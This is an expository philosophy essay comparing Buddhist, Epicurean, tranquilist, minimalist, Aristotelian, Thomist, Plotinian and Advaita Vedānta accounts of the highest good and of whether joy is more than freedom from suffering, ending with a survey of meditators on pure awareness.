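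The dispute also matters for animals. Baker explains that, in Buddhist psychology, only a being with at least a minimal sense of being someone can feel aversion. He thinks it extremely plausible that cows, chickens, pigs and fish are averse to pain. A few simpler species might feel pain without aversion. If so, a Buddhist of Baker's kind would see nothing bad in their pain, but many utilitarians would want to relieve it.

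### Pleasures that nobody feels

In *Many Things to Be Felt*, another early discourse, the monk Udāyin tells a carpenter that the Buddha has described three feelings, which are pleasure, pain and neither. The carpenter insists that he described only two, because the Buddha has called the neutral one a peaceful and sublime pleasure. The Buddha says that both men are right, since he has counted feelings in several ways for different purposes. He then ranks ten kinds of pleasure, calling each "more excellent" and "more sublime" than the one before.

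The ranking starts with the five senses, moves through four jhanas (meditative absorptions) and four even subtler states, and ends with cessation, in which perception and feeling stop. In a related discourse, *Unbinding* (the translator's word for nirvana), the Buddha's disciple Sāriputta goes through the meditative states in the same order and names what would disturb each one.

| State | What it is like | What would disturb it |
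|---|---|---|
| Pleasures of the senses | Agreeable sights, sounds, smells, tastes and touches | (Sāriputta names nothing) |
| First jhana | Rapture and pleasure from seclusion, with some thinking | Thoughts of sensual things |
| Second jhana | Rapture and pleasure from concentration, without thinking | Attention to thinking |
| Third jhana | Bodily pleasure and equanimity, without rapture | Attention to rapture |
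| Fourth jhana | Pure equanimity and mindfulness, with neither pleasure nor pain | Attention to the equanimity itself |
| Infinite space | No perception of physical form | Attention to form |
| Infinite consciousness | No perception of infinite space | Attention to infinite space |
| Nothingness | The perception that "there is nothing" | Attention to infinite consciousness |
| Neither perception nor non-perception | No perception of nothingness | Attention to nothingness |
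| Cessation | No perception or feeling | (Sāriputta names nothing) |

Buddhist accounts rank the fourth jhana above the third, although the third contains pleasure and the fourth contains neither pleasure nor pain. Someone who measures value by valence would expect the fourth to be worse. Piya Tan, in *Bahuvedaniya Sutta*, reports an ancient commentator's explanation that this neutral feeling counts as pleasure because it is peaceful and sublime. Sidgwick could have agreed, since his definition of pleasure requires only that the person find the feeling desirable, and a meditator may well find deep calm desirable.

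But Sidgwick's definition cannot cover cessation, because the meditator then has no feeling to find desirable. The Buddha expects people to object, asking how he can call the end of feeling a pleasure. He tells his followers to answer that he does not limit pleasure to pleasant feeling. The commentator adds a distinction between felt and unfelt pleasure. According to a note in an English translation of the *Majjhima Nikaya*, the collection that contains this discourse, he calls both pleasure because both are free of pain.

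When Sāriputta tells some monks that nirvana is pleasant, Udāyin asks what pleasure there can be where nothing is felt. "Just that is the pleasure here," Sāriputta replies, and he gives an argument which suggests that this is more than an unusual use of the word. If sensual thoughts intrude on a monk in the first jhana, they afflict him as pain afflicts a healthy person. In the second jhana thinking is the affliction, and in the third it is rapture. So what a meditator enjoys at one level becomes a disturbance at a higher one. Every affliction is dukkha, so each step upward removes some dukkha, until none is left at the highest level.

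People sometimes notice a refrigerator's hum only when it stops, and then feel relieved and realise that it had been bothering them. Sāriputta may be describing a similar experience, since the meditator discovers that rapture was tiring only once it has faded. Cessation differs, however, because nobody is aware of anything during it, whereas people can hear the quiet after the hum stops.

His argument shows that cessation is free of affliction, but so is dreamless sleep. To conclude that cessation is better than the bliss of the third jhana, he also needs to assume that freedom from affliction matters more than any pleasure. He does say that the monk, unlike a sleeper, sees something with discernment, and that this permanently ends the defilements, such as craving, that cause dukkha. That would make cessation extremely valuable for its effects, even if it had no value while it lasted.

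### Whether nirvana is good or only not bad

Baker describes two views of what a person gains by ending dukkha, which he calls strong pessimism and tentative optimism. According to strong pessimism, dukkha is bad and its absence is neutral, so nothing is ever good and awakening brings a person from a negative state to a neutral one. According to tentative optimism, life contains real goods, though dukkha outweighs them in the world as it is, and freedom from dukkha can be good in itself.

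Suppose an afternoon contains 10 units of enjoyment and 3 units of dukkha. The strong pessimist ignores the enjoyment and values the afternoon at −3, so the person would have been better off asleep. The tentative optimist values it at 7. An awakened person's afternoon, with no dukkha, has a value of zero for the strong pessimist but may have great value for the tentative optimist.

Many Buddhist passages sound strongly pessimistic. The Buddha says that every feeling, whether pleasant, painful or neutral, is burning with craving, hatred and delusion. He says that the tears a person has shed over countless lives exceed the water in the four great oceans. In a verse in *Handful of Leaves*, an anthology of translations, he tells a visitor that he knows liberation through the ending of perception and consciousness and the stilling of feelings. Bhikkhu Brahmāli, a Theravāda monk, argues in *What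 the Nikāyas Say and Do Not Say about Nibbāna* that final nirvana, which follows an awakened person's death, is only the ending of the five aggregates that make up a person (body, feeling, perception, volition and consciousness), and that no special form of consciousness remains.

If Brahmāli is right, nobody is left to enjoy final nirvana. This supports the claim that final nirvana is not a positive good, but not the strong pessimist's further claim that nothing in life is good. A person can be glad that a long illness is over and still think she had some good days during it.

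On the other side, Baker cites a discourse in which the Buddha calls nirvana "the greatest bliss". He also cites Śāntideva, an eighth-century Mahāyāna monk, who asks what would be the point of a liberation without sweetness. The remark about bliss is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Buddha elsewhere uses the language of pleasure to describe states without any feeling. Śāntideva's question is better evidence, but he wrote more than a thousand years after the Buddha.

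Baker adds that the Buddha denied that final nirvana is nonexistence. In the translation in *The Bliss of Total Freedom*, an anthology on nirvana, the Buddha tells the wanderer Vaccha that neither "reappears" nor "does not reappear" applies to an awakened person after death. He compares such a person to the ocean, deep and hard to fathom. The passage counts equally against being sure that final nirvana is nothing and being sure that it is a blissful existence.

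Baker's best arguments do not depend on these descriptions of nirvana. He imagines someone walking beside a lake as sunlight breaks through the clouds. She feels uplifted and grateful to be alive. Part of her mind may still want the colours to be brighter, and she cannot make the view last, so the experience contains some dukkha. Baker argues that it can still be good overall, just as a masterpiece with a single misprint is still a masterpiece. The Buddha taught that dukkha is present throughout unawakened life, but it does not follow that dukkha outweighs everything else.

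A strong pessimist might reply that the walker is deluded, since Buddhists hold that unawakened people are badly mistaken about what will make them happy. Baker answers with a discourse in which the Buddha tells ordinary villagers to take up whatever they know for themselves to be wholesome and to lead to happiness. That advice would be useless if the villagers could never recognise anything good. Baker concedes that, on a Buddhist view, human lives so far may have contained more bad than good in total, but denies that this must be true of every possible unawakened life.

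Daniel Breyer (2015), in *The Cessation of Suffering and Buddhist Axiology*, argues that in the Pali tradition the cessation of suffering is the only intrinsic good. He calls this the Nirodha View, after the Pali word for cessation. The view differs from strong pessimism because it recognises one good, but it is much narrower than the common-sense view that pleasure, friendship and knowledge are all good in themselves. Baker cites Breyer to support the idea that Buddhists value the conscious experience of being free from dukkha, not simply the absence of dukkha, which would mean that a stone lacks this good even though it never suffers.

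Other scholars find more goods in the same discourses. In *Value pluralism in early Buddhist ethics*, Abraham Vélez de Cea argues that early Buddhists treated prosperity and a good reputation as worth pursuing, and that such benefits would still have value even if they always resulted from spiritual progress. Damien Keown holds that nirvana consists of virtues that are good in themselves, and compares it to eudaimonia, Aristotle's term for a flourishing life. Love of All Wisdom's *Aristotelian vs Buddhist eudaimonia* (2020) objects that Aristotle's eudaimonia must include everything we desire for its own sake, whereas nirvana could be the highest good for Buddhists without including, for example, friendship.

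Harris doubts that the discourses can settle the matter, because they do not clearly distinguish what is good in itself from what is good as a means. Praise of compassion, for example, could mean that compassion is good in itself, that it leads to a mind free of suffering, or that it helps people get the freedom they want. Breyer's view depends on this distinction. The view may be the simplest theory that fits the emphasis on ending dukkha, but it is more definite than anything the Buddha is recorded as saying.

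Someone can also accept Breyer's interpretation but reject the view. In *Beyond the removal of suffering* (Love of All Wisdom, 2017), Lele, a Buddhist, quotes Śāntideva's remark that "no one disputes" that we should prevent suffering. Lele replies that many people do dispute that preventing it should take precedence over everything else they value.

### Śāntideva and the suffering of others

Early Buddhists urged kindness and compassion towards all beings, but Baker thinks they did so mainly because these qualities help a person towards her own liberation. He agrees with the philosopher Jake Davis that the early path leads to the end of dukkha in one's own experience. In the Mahāyāna, the ideal person is instead a bodhisattva, who is close to liberation but chooses further lives to help others.

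Śāntideva wrote *A Guide to the Bodhisattva Way of Life* to inspire readers to become bodhisattvas. He argues that because everyone experiences suffering and happiness alike, and there are no lasting selves, my pain is no more worth preventing than yours. So I should relieve other people's suffering because it is suffering, just as mine is. He concludes that if we must prevent any suffering, we must prevent all of it.

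A critic can reply that denying the self does not remove every difference between people. Buddhists accept that a person is a causally connected series of mental and physical events. My toothache tomorrow belongs to the same series as my present thoughts, and yours does not, which might give me a reason to care more about mine. Śāntideva could answer that belonging to the same series is no better a reason to favour one pain over another than living on the same street. Baker compares Śāntideva's argument with Derek Parfit's defence of impartial ethics, which also relies partly on an unusual view of personal identity.

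Charles Goodman, a scholar of Buddhist ethics, reads Śāntideva as a consequentialist, someone who thinks the right act is the one with the best results. Several verses support this reading. Śāntideva allows a compassionate person to break moral rules when she sees that it will do good, and he says she must cause one being's suffering if it will end the suffering of many. These views, together with his impartiality, bring him close to utilitarianism.

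But consequentialism is also a theory about why acts are right. A nurse who always does what most reduces her patients' suffering might do so because it produces the best outcome or because compassion requires it, and she would behave the same way in both cases. Śāntideva describes in his verses what a bodhisattva does, but he rarely says which explanation he accepts.

Baker adds his own objection to Goodman's reading. According to some traditional Buddhist accounts, the universe contains infinitely many suffering beings. If so, helping a finite number of them does not reduce the total amount of suffering, and someone who aimed only to reduce it would have no reason to help anyone. Modern consequentialists worry about this problem, but Buddhists, who vow to save all beings even though they are numberless, seem not to have. Baker does not think this is decisive, and it may show only that nobody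 had noticed the problem.

Jay Garfield reads Buddhist ethics as what he calls moral phenomenology. He thinks the main aim of Buddhist ethical practice is to change how we see things, and that better conduct follows. For example, someone whose colleague wins a prize may at first see it as a slight to herself, but with training she might see a friend's good fortune and be glad. On Garfield's reading, this second view is also more accurate, because she is not the centre of the world.

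For a hedonist, the colleague's friend is better off because gladness feels better than envy. On Garfield's reading, her gladness also reflects the world more accurately. Baker notes that one could go further and treat seeing the world clearly as the only thing good in itself. Everyone's welfare would then matter because a person who sees clearly will care about it. He does not attribute this view to Garfield, and he doubts that there is decisive evidence for any of these interpretations.

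All of these interpretations must allow for compassion in a person free of suffering. Antoine Panaïoti (2014), in *Are Freedom from Suffering and Boundless Compassion Contradictory Ideals?*, examines the apparent conflict. Compassion seems to involve being pained by another's pain, so a perfectly compassionate person would seem to suffer constantly. The discourse of the two arrows suggests one reply. She might feel pain at the sight of an injured child without being distressed by that pain, and might help the child better as a result. Harris reports that Buddhist sources disagree about whether awakened people have mental pain at all, so not every Buddhist could accept this reply.

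### What changes without rebirth

The Buddha and his early followers believed that unawakened beings are reborn each time they die. In the *Pathama Sukha Sutta* (Access to Insight), Sāriputta says that rebirth is painful and non-rebirth is pleasant, because anyone who is reborn can expect heat, cold, hunger and thirst.

Rebirth makes ordinary help look inadequate, which Baker calls the samsaric futility problem, after samsara, the cycle of rebirth. If we made someone the happiest person in the world, she would still die and face dukkha in her next life. Even a perfect society would give its members only temporary relief. Buddhists believe that some beings live as very happy gods, but those lives end too, and the gods may enjoy themselves so much that they forget to seek awakening. The only permanent help is to remove the delusion, craving and aversion that keep the cycle going.

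Many Buddhists today doubt that rebirth happens. If it doesn't, a long and mostly happy life is no longer a brief break from a much worse cycle of lives, and relieving poverty or illness can do lasting good. A person might then reasonably try to reduce craving, instead of trying to end it completely as the early Buddhists did.

Giving up belief in rebirth also creates a difficulty. The philosopher Jan Westerhoff points out that if the goal is only to end one's own suffering, and death ends it for good, death would achieve the goal without any Buddhist practice. A monk similarly told Baker that Buddhism without belief in rebirth is "nihilism with a happy face". A strong pessimist could reply only that people should stay alive to help others, and would still have to rank a universe without life above this one. Baker regards that as a decisive reason to reject strong pessimism. The optimistic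 reading avoids this problem because it holds that a life can be good to live, and that a life free of dukkha is better still.

So a modern Buddhist who does not believe in rebirth has a strong reason to be an optimist in Baker's sense. But that reason is not evidence of what the early Buddhists thought. They believed that death without awakening leads to another birth, so they could call non-rebirth the goal without implying that death would achieve it.

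Modern versions often leave out renunciation as well. Harris stresses that Indian Buddhists thought a homeless monk with a robe and a begging bowl lived better than a householder who seemed to have everything. In one discourse, monks overhear Bhaddiya, a king who had become a monk, repeating "what bliss" as he meditates. They assume he is daydreaming about his old riches. He explains that as king he lived in fear despite his guards, and that he is at ease only now that he owns almost nothing. Lukas Gloor's tranquilism, set out in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, is a theory of well-being that draws on the Buddhist account of craving, and someone can accept it without believing in rebirth or giving up their possessions.

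## Tranquilism: experience is best when nothing is craved

In *Tranquilism* (2017), Gloor treats freedom from craving as necessary and sufficient for a moment of experience to be as good as it can be. So a quiet moment without craving is already perfect, and an ecstatic moment falls short if it contains any craving. The stronger the craving, the worse the moment. Hedonists put neutral experience in the middle of their scale, with pleasure above it and pain below, whereas Gloor puts every experience without craving at the top and all others below it.

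For him, a craving is always a conscious need to change the current experience. It can start with the thought of something pleasant, as when a smoker imagines a cigarette, or with a present discomfort, such as a tight shoe. Pain itself is not a craving, so in his view nothing is wrong with the experience if someone feels pain without minding it, as patients with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report.

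Cravings are need-based desires, which people cannot help feeling once they arise. Reflection-based desires come from thinking about one's goals. A student may want a degree, for example, without feeling any need for her present experience to change. The two kinds of desire often conflict. Someone who craves a drink but thinks drinking would spoil her plans may look for company to take her mind off it.

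On Gloor's view, being distracted from a craving leaves nothing to regret, because the object of the craving does not matter. He imagines sitting at work and longing for the beach, then starting to enjoy a conversation with a colleague and forgetting about the beach. He never gets there, but nothing bothers him any more. If wellbeing meant getting what one wants, he would still have missed something.

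Tranquilism ranks experiences one moment at a time, and Gloor stresses that it is not a complete moral theory. A tranquilist can therefore say, on other grounds, that a life spent entirely on video games lacks something important even if every moment of it is perfect. If cravings were all that mattered, preventing a little suffering could justify killing happy people who want to go on living. Gloor admits that tranquilism gives counterintuitive answers in such cases, and he relies on other considerations, such as people's goals, to override them.

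### What Gloor takes from Buddhism and Epicurus

Gloor adopts the Buddhist view of craving, though his definition does not mention the illusion of a lasting self. He also views ordinary life more favourably than Buddhists do, because he thinks anyone absorbed in music or a game can have a moment with nothing wrong in it.

His other model is Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BCE and made ataraxia, or freedom from disturbance in the soul, part of the goal of life. In his *Letter to Menoeceus* (translated by Cyril Bailey in 1926), Epicurus says that we need pleasure only when its absence pains us. Bread and water give the highest pleasure to a hungry person, and once the pain of want has gone, plain food is as pleasant as a banquet. He therefore advises people to sort their desires into natural and vain ones. Only a few of the natural desires are necessary for happiness, bodily ease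 or survival, and those few are easy to satisfy.

Epicurus called this condition pleasure, which confused people even in his own time. In *Vitae philosophorum* (translated in 1925), a collection of philosophers' lives, Diogenes Laertius explains that Epicurus recognised pleasures of rest, such as peace of mind, as well as pleasures of motion, such as joy. His rivals the Cyrenaics counted only pleasures of motion. Epicurus held that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain has gone. In *De Finibus*, a dialogue by the Roman statesman Cicero, an Epicurean adds that pleasure can then vary but not increase.

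Suppose someone has a painless afternoon and then puts on some music. An Epicurean could say that the afternoon feels no better with the music, or that it feels better but is not better. The philosopher Simon Knutsson describes the scholar Purinton's reading of Epicurus, which takes the second view. On this reading, painlessness feels neither pleasant nor painful, yet no condition is better. Gloor similarly accepts that some experiences are more pleasurable than others, but denies that the extra pleasure makes a moment better when nobody was craving it.

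### Four states, scored twice

The invented scores below show where tranquilism and hedonism differ. Each state lasts an hour, and neither the bliss nor the contentment contains any craving.

| State | Hedonism | Tranquilism |
|---|---|---|
| Intense bliss | +10 | 0 |
| Quiet contentment | +2 | 0 |
| Mild headache | −3 | −3 |
| Dreamless sleep | 0 | 0 |

A hedonist ranks bliss first, then contentment, then sleep, then the headache. A tranquilist ranks the first three equally and only the headache lower. The headache scores −3 in both columns, but the hedonist's score measures how unpleasant it feels, while the tranquilist's measures how strongly the person needs it to stop.

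Hedonism and tranquilism don't rank any two of these states in opposite orders, but they can do so for combinations of them. Suppose someone must choose between an hour of headache followed by an hour of bliss, and two hours of sleep. If we add up the hours, the hedonist gets 7 for the first option and 0 for the second, so she chooses the headache and the bliss. The tranquilist gets −3 and 0, so he chooses sleep. Gloor's formula applies only to single moments, however, so adding up the hours is a further step. If the person felt a slight craving for the bliss to be stronger, a tranquilist might score it at −1, below quiet contentment.

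The zero for sleep is an added assumption in both columns, because a theory of which experiences are good does not imply a score for having none. Gloor credits the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö with this point about hedonism. Gloor then extends his own theory by arguing that if a state is a problem only when someone experiences it as one, being unconscious is not a problem. This seems a natural extension, but a tranquilist could reject it and leave sleep without a score.

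With the extension, tranquilism supports Epicurus's view that death is nothing to us. He argued that we are never present at the same time as death. Critics reply that death can still be bad for us by taking away pleasures we would have had. But if a pleasant day is no better than no experience at all, losing it leaves us no worse off. Epicurus did not conclude that people would be better off dead. He thought a wise man neither flees life nor fears its end, and he scorned the saying that it is good not to be born.

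### The warm bed

Gloor's main argument is that when people chase a pleasure on impulse, they do so to get rid of the craving that thinking about the pleasure causes, not because the future pleasure would be good. He points out that a different pleasure, or even sleep, often ends the craving just as well.

Gloor illustrates this with a choice at three in the morning. You are half-asleep in a comfortable bed, neither thirsty nor too hot or cold, with no reason to get up. You learn that the most intense pleasure of your life is available nearby. To reach it you must walk through the cold for a minute. The pleasure will last two hours, and then you will go back to sleep and forget all of it. You might go because you have decided you want a life with a lot of pleasure, or because you imagine the pleasure and start to crave it. If neither happens, you will stay in bed, and he finds that perfectly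 acceptable.

Many people will agree that they would stay in bed, but a hedonist can explain this by drowsiness. Suppose instead that you will suffer two hours of agony later that night, and then forget it, unless you walk through the cold for a minute now. You may be too sleepy to fear the agony or want to move, yet staying in bed would be a terrible choice. So being content now does not show that the experience you could have later is unimportant. Gloor can answer that the agony would be full of cravings, whereas missing the pleasure causes none. That is consistent, but it uses tranquilism to judge the case, so the case no longer gives us a separate reason to believe the theory.

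### Objections and replies

Gloor argues that someone absorbed in eating potatoes, with no thought of anything else, finds nothing wrong with the moment. Most people prefer pizza and enjoy it more, but he says they are comparing the two meals from outside. He likens this to the usual reply to John Stuart Mill, who thought it better to be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied fool. According to that reply, the fool does not notice that he lacks philosophy, so his life is no worse for it from the inside.

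The reply shows that the potato eater has no complaint, but it leaves open whether her moment could have been better. The comparison with Mill is also weaker than it looks, because the fool's lack of philosophy makes no difference to how his experience feels to him, while the extra pleasure of pizza is part of how the meal feels to the person eating it. Gloor says that this pleasure is as irrelevant as a difference in endorphins, but the eater feels the pleasure, and nobody feels an endorphin level as such.

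The peaks of life, such as holding one's newborn child or reuniting with a lover after years of forced separation, are a harder case for him. It seems absurd to rate them no higher than a contented evening. Gloor thinks much of their power comes from what they mean in the person's life. The same feelings would lose much of their appeal if someone had produced them by trickery and false memories. He is probably right, and since tranquilism does not deny that achieving one's goals may matter, he can say the real reunion is worth more than the faked one. But the faked reunion would still contain overwhelming joy. To say that this joy is no better than contentment, Gloor has to fall back on his answer about the potatoes.

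Depression can leave a person without any drive to change her situation, which looks like a terrible state without craving. Gloor answers that a lack of drive is different from a lack of need. A depressed person may urgently need to feel different but be unable to do anything about it, or see no hope of success. This answer works for many cases, but Gloor also claims that if she had no such need, we would not call the feeling bad in the first place, which assumes what the objector doubts. Someone might feel only a dull emptiness, with no wish for it to lift, and a tranquilist would have to call her state perfect, while a hedonist can say it is worse than joy.

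Readers of an early draft also raised the case of eager anticipation. A woman planning a holiday enjoys picturing something she does not yet have. Gloor says she is not craving anything, because she already feels good and does not need her present feelings to turn into holiday feelings. This reply succeeds, since craving, as he defines it, requires a need to change the present experience. But it limits his argument about motivation. He concedes that a person might be motivated entirely by anticipation, so his statement that suffering always moves us applies only to need-based motives, which he has defined as cravings.

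### Minimalist views and the offsetting premise

Tranquilism is one of the theories that Teo Ajantaival (2023), in *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, calls minimalist, meaning that they treat a better life entirely as one with less that is bad in it. Some of these theories concern things outside experience. Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism, for example, counts a frustrated preference as bad and a satisfied one as merely not bad, whether or not the person is aware of either. A minimalist who cares about knowledge can similarly treat ignorance as bad and knowledge as merely the absence of ignorance. The chapter appears in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024), which covers many minimalist views. Ajantaival's own view focuses on experience and gives priority to preventing unbearable suffering.

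These theories reject the offsetting premise, that enough independent good can always make up for any bad, at least within one life. Ajantaival objects that, under this premise, a "rollercoaster life" with long periods of unbearable agony could be better than a completely untroubled one if it also contained enough joy. With invented numbers, if the untroubled life is worth 500 and the agony −1,000, more than 1,500 units of joy would make the rollercoaster life better. He asks what could justify this, given that the joy relieves none of the agony.

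The example is powerful, but it concerns the worst suffering there is. Someone can hold that no amount of joy makes up for torture and still think that a good holiday makes up for a sunburn. A person can also reject the offsetting premise without denying that joy is good. Ajantaival mentions philosophers who hold that pleasure is good in itself but cannot compensate for suffering. Denying that joy is good is awkward too, because if only bad experience counts, seventy years of delight with a single pinprick are worse for the person living them than seventy untroubled years without any delight.

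Ajantaival also gives reasons to doubt that joy is the opposite of suffering. He says many people who look in their own experience for a positive counterpart to suffering do not find one. They may have mistaken relief from boredom or discomfort for something good in itself, much as a room can seem bright to someone coming out of a dark one.

### Whether joy is more than freedom from trouble

Critics reply that joy seems good in itself. Cicero complained that every Latin speaker uses the word for pleasure to mean joy in the mind and a surge of delight in the body, both of which a person can lack without being in pain. Sinhababu holds that how good an experience feels varies along a continuous scale, and nothing in his account implies that experience feels best as soon as trouble ends.

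Knutsson (2022) discusses an example from the scholar Tim O'Keefe, who imagines being full, warm and hydrated and then greatly enjoying a small chocolate. The chocolate seems to add pleasure without removing any pain. Knutsson answers that someone who is full and warm may still be bored, tense or faintly dissatisfied, and that the chocolate may have removed one of these disturbances. He lists more than a hundred disturbances that a wholly undisturbed person would have to be free from, and says he cannot remember any experience of his own that was free from all of them.

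Knutsson reports a good objection to this defence, which two people sent him independently. Disturbances we cannot find even when we look for them are presumably slight, so removing them should make only a slight difference, yet great joy seems far better than ordinary calm.

His defence also creates a problem for Gloor. If almost every waking moment contains some disturbance, then so do eating the plate of potatoes and lying in the comfortable bed, and neither experience is perfect. Gloor says that intense pleasure makes us unaware of such disturbances, and that they then cease to exist. A tranquilist would therefore have to rank bliss above most of what people call contentment, as a hedonist does.

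Another argument for the value of joy starts from Gloor's own explanation of suffering. He says craving is bad because a person who craves judges her present experience as something to change. Joy often seems to include the opposite judgement, that the experience should continue. If the first judgement makes a moment bad, it is hard to see why the second should not make one good. Gloor replies that some happiness includes no wish for it to continue, since people who feel content after taking a sleeping pill rarely try to stay awake to enjoy it. The critic can accept this and claim only that joy is good when it does include that wish. Gloor also replies that even an accurate description of joy doesn't settle whether we should value creating it. That is true, but an accurate description of craving doesn't settle whether we should value preventing it either.

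Philosophers who deny that pleasure has intrinsic value give tranquilists only limited support. Broi (2026), in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, argues that the felt quality of pleasure probably reduces to a physical or functional state that motivates us to continue the pleasure. If so, any value pleasure has depends on our attitude to it, which would undermine the hedonist's claim that the feeling is good regardless of attitude. But this would not make joy worthless, because people want it to continue.

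Gloor does not say that people who prize joy are wrong. He rejects the idea that everyone has reason to adopt the same goals, and he expects that people who often feel euphoric anticipation, or who seldom have strong cravings, may find tranquilism less appealing. He therefore cannot say that the person who walks out into the cold has made a mistake, even though he can defend the one who stays in bed.

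## Contemplation and pure awareness as the highest good

Aristotle, Plotinus and Thomas Aquinas placed the highest good in knowing the highest reality. They thought that joy follows from this knowledge but is not what makes it good. They would have found it absurd that, on Gloor's view, a contented hour spent eating potatoes can be as good as a vision of God. In Advaita Vedānta, a school of Hindu philosophy, the highest reality is awareness itself, and liberation means recognising that one has always been that awareness.

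### Aristotle and Aquinas on knowing the highest things

In the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that the happiest activity is contemplation. He means dwelling on truths one already understands, rather than meditating or searching for answers. An astronomer, for example, might go over her explanation of an eclipse for the pleasure of seeing how it fits together. Contemplation exercises our best ability, the intellect, on the best things there are to know. We can keep it up for longer than other activities, and we want nothing further from it, whereas a general fights for the sake of peace. Aristotle adds that the gods are supremely happy and that contemplation is the only activity worthy of them, since it would be ridiculous to imagine them signing contracts or repaying deposits.

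Aristotle thinks contemplation is extremely pleasant, but he compares pleasure to the bloom of youth, which completes something already in its prime. He says nobody would choose to keep a child's mind for life in return for the greatest pleasures a child can have, and that we would want to see, remember and know things even if they brought us no pleasure. A hedonist can answer that sight and memory are so useful that we struggle to judge them apart from their uses. This answer works less well for astronomy, which Aristotle prized partly because it had no use.

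Aquinas, a thirteenth-century friar, gave the view a Christian form in the *Summa Theologiae*. He distinguishes the thing a person wants from having it. A miser's goal is money in one sense, and having money in another. For human beings, Aquinas argues, the goal is God, and having God is an act of the intellect. Wanting money does not give the miser money, and he cannot enjoy having it until he has it. In the same way, a person must first take hold of God by seeing what God is, and delight follows from the seeing.

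Aquinas argues from curiosity that perfect happiness requires seeing the essence of God, the first cause. Someone who sees an eclipse wants to know what caused it, and learning only that it has a cause does not satisfy her. He thinks that people who wonder about the world as a whole will likewise remain unsatisfied until they see the essence of its first cause. He believes this happens only after death and with God's help, though philosophers can have an imperfect happiness on earth.

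The argument shows that curious people want to understand causes, but not that understanding the first cause would leave them with nothing else to want. A woman who saw God might still miss her brother. Aquinas replies that a single soul would be happy with God even if it had no neighbour to love, and that friends add to the happiness of heaven but are not essential to it. Readers who think friendship is good in itself are unlikely to be convinced.

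If a drug gave someone exactly the delight of the souls in heaven, but she knew nothing of God, Aquinas's account implies that she would still lack the highest good, though he did not discuss such a case. He holds that the will rests in an activity because the activity is good, so the delight of resting in it cannot be what makes it good. A hedonist would say that she loses nothing by not knowing God, as long as her delight is the same.

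A stronger drug might also produce a convincing vision. But Aquinas believes that in the real vision God himself is present to the intellect, without any image in between. The drug could provide only an image, so the drugged woman and the saint would have different experiences even if neither could tell them apart. Aquinas can therefore agree that the highest good is a kind of experience, while denying that anyone could have it without its object. Lee's looser experientialism similarly allows that appreciating a real Vermeer is an experience no one could have without the painting.

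### Plotinus on happiness that goes unnoticed

Plotinus, who taught in Rome in the third century CE, also located happiness in the life of the intellect. In *Enneads* I.4, his treatise on happiness, he asks whether a sage is still happy when illness or magic has made him unconscious. He answers that he is, because a man can be wise without noticing it, just as he can be healthy or handsome without noticing it. Plotinus accepts that happiness requires wisdom in action, but says that the action continues in a part of the soul that never sleeps.

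Plotinus compares ordinary awareness to a mirror. When the mirror is smooth and still, it reflects whatever stands in front of it. If it breaks, the image disappears but the object is still there. In the same way, he thinks, we notice our own highest thinking only when the imagination reflects it, and a disturbance in the body can break the reflection without stopping the thought. He adds that noticing can even interfere with what we are doing. A reader need not be aware that he is reading, especially when he is concentrating, and a brave man need not be thinking about his bravery.

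The absorbed reader supports only part of this conclusion. He is not thinking about his reading, but the story may be vivid to him, so his case shows that people can be happy without noticing it. The unconscious sage, however, seems to experience nothing at all. We can count him as happy only if we accept that part of his soul is always awake. Otherwise, he is more like a sleeping mathematician, who still knows her theorems but is not enjoying them.

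Sāriputta found pleasure in a state where nothing is felt, whereas Plotinus thinks the sage's intellect stays fully awake and only his everyday consciousness is lost. An experientialist might ask what good this does the sick man. Plotinus replies that the man is the activity of his intellect, so he is active whenever it is. Anyone who identifies him instead with the unconscious patient will think the happiness belongs to someone else.

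### Being, consciousness and bliss

Śaṅkara, who probably lived in the eighth century CE, is the most influential philosopher of Advaita Vedānta. He taught that only brahman, a single unchanging reality, is ultimately real, and that each person's true self is identical with it. Advaitins describe brahman as being, consciousness and bliss. They mean that bliss is brahman's nature, rather than one of three parts or a feeling it happens to have. On this view, each person's true self is therefore already bliss.

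Advaitins explain liberation with a story about ten men who cross a river and then count themselves to check that everyone is safe. Each man forgets to include himself and finds only nine, so they mourn a tenth man they believe has drowned. A passer-by tells the man who is counting, "You are the tenth." Their grief ends because nobody was ever missing. Advaitins think study and meditation likewise reveal a bliss that is already there, by removing the ignorance that hides it. For Aquinas, by contrast, a human being and God always remain distinct, and a person who sees God receives something new.

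The *Taittirīya Upaniṣad*, one of the scriptures on which Śaṅkara wrote a commentary, measures bliss in units of the joy of a strong, well-educated young man who owns the whole earth and all its wealth. It then names ten higher kinds of joy, mostly those of spirits and gods, each a hundred times greater than the one before. The last, the bliss of brahman, comes to 100 billion billion units. The scale resembles Bentham's arithmetic of pleasure. But the text adds that a person who knows the scriptures and is free from desire has each of the ten higher joys too, so one reaches the top by wanting less, without acquiring anything the gods have.

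Advaitins also find evidence in ordinary sleep. Someone who wakes from a dreamless night may say that she slept happily and knew nothing. Advaitins argue that she could not remember this unless some awareness had been present. Philosophers of the rival Nyāya school replied that she infers it from feeling rested. The Nyāya explanation is simpler, but if the Advaitins are right, there is awareness even in dreamless sleep, which Lee and many others take to be blank.

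Vātsyāyana, an early Nyāya philosopher, thought liberation was only the end of pain and contained no bliss. He argued that a person who longs for everlasting pleasure is still attached and so is not free. An Advaitin can answer that the liberated person no longer longs for bliss, because she has discovered that she never lacked it. That answer depends on the claim that her true self is brahman, and someone who doubts that claim has no reason to expect bliss once desire has gone.

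### A survey of 1,403 meditators

Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, tried to describe pure awareness without assuming anything about brahman or God. They asked meditators about experiences in which a person is aware of awareness itself, whether or not anything else is present. Early in 2020, Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who has meditated for decades, emailed committed practitioners a link to the questionnaire and asked them to pass it on. He and Alex Gamma then invited meditation groups through social media, and offered €50 to each of the first 1,000 people to answer every question.

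The survey received 3,627 responses in five languages, and 1,403 were usable. The usable group had a median age of 52, and 77% meditated regularly. More than half lived in Germany. Vipassanā, a Buddhist practice of observing whatever arises, was the most common technique, followed by Zen. Among everyone who answered an opening question about whether they had ever experienced pure awareness, 91.5% said yes.

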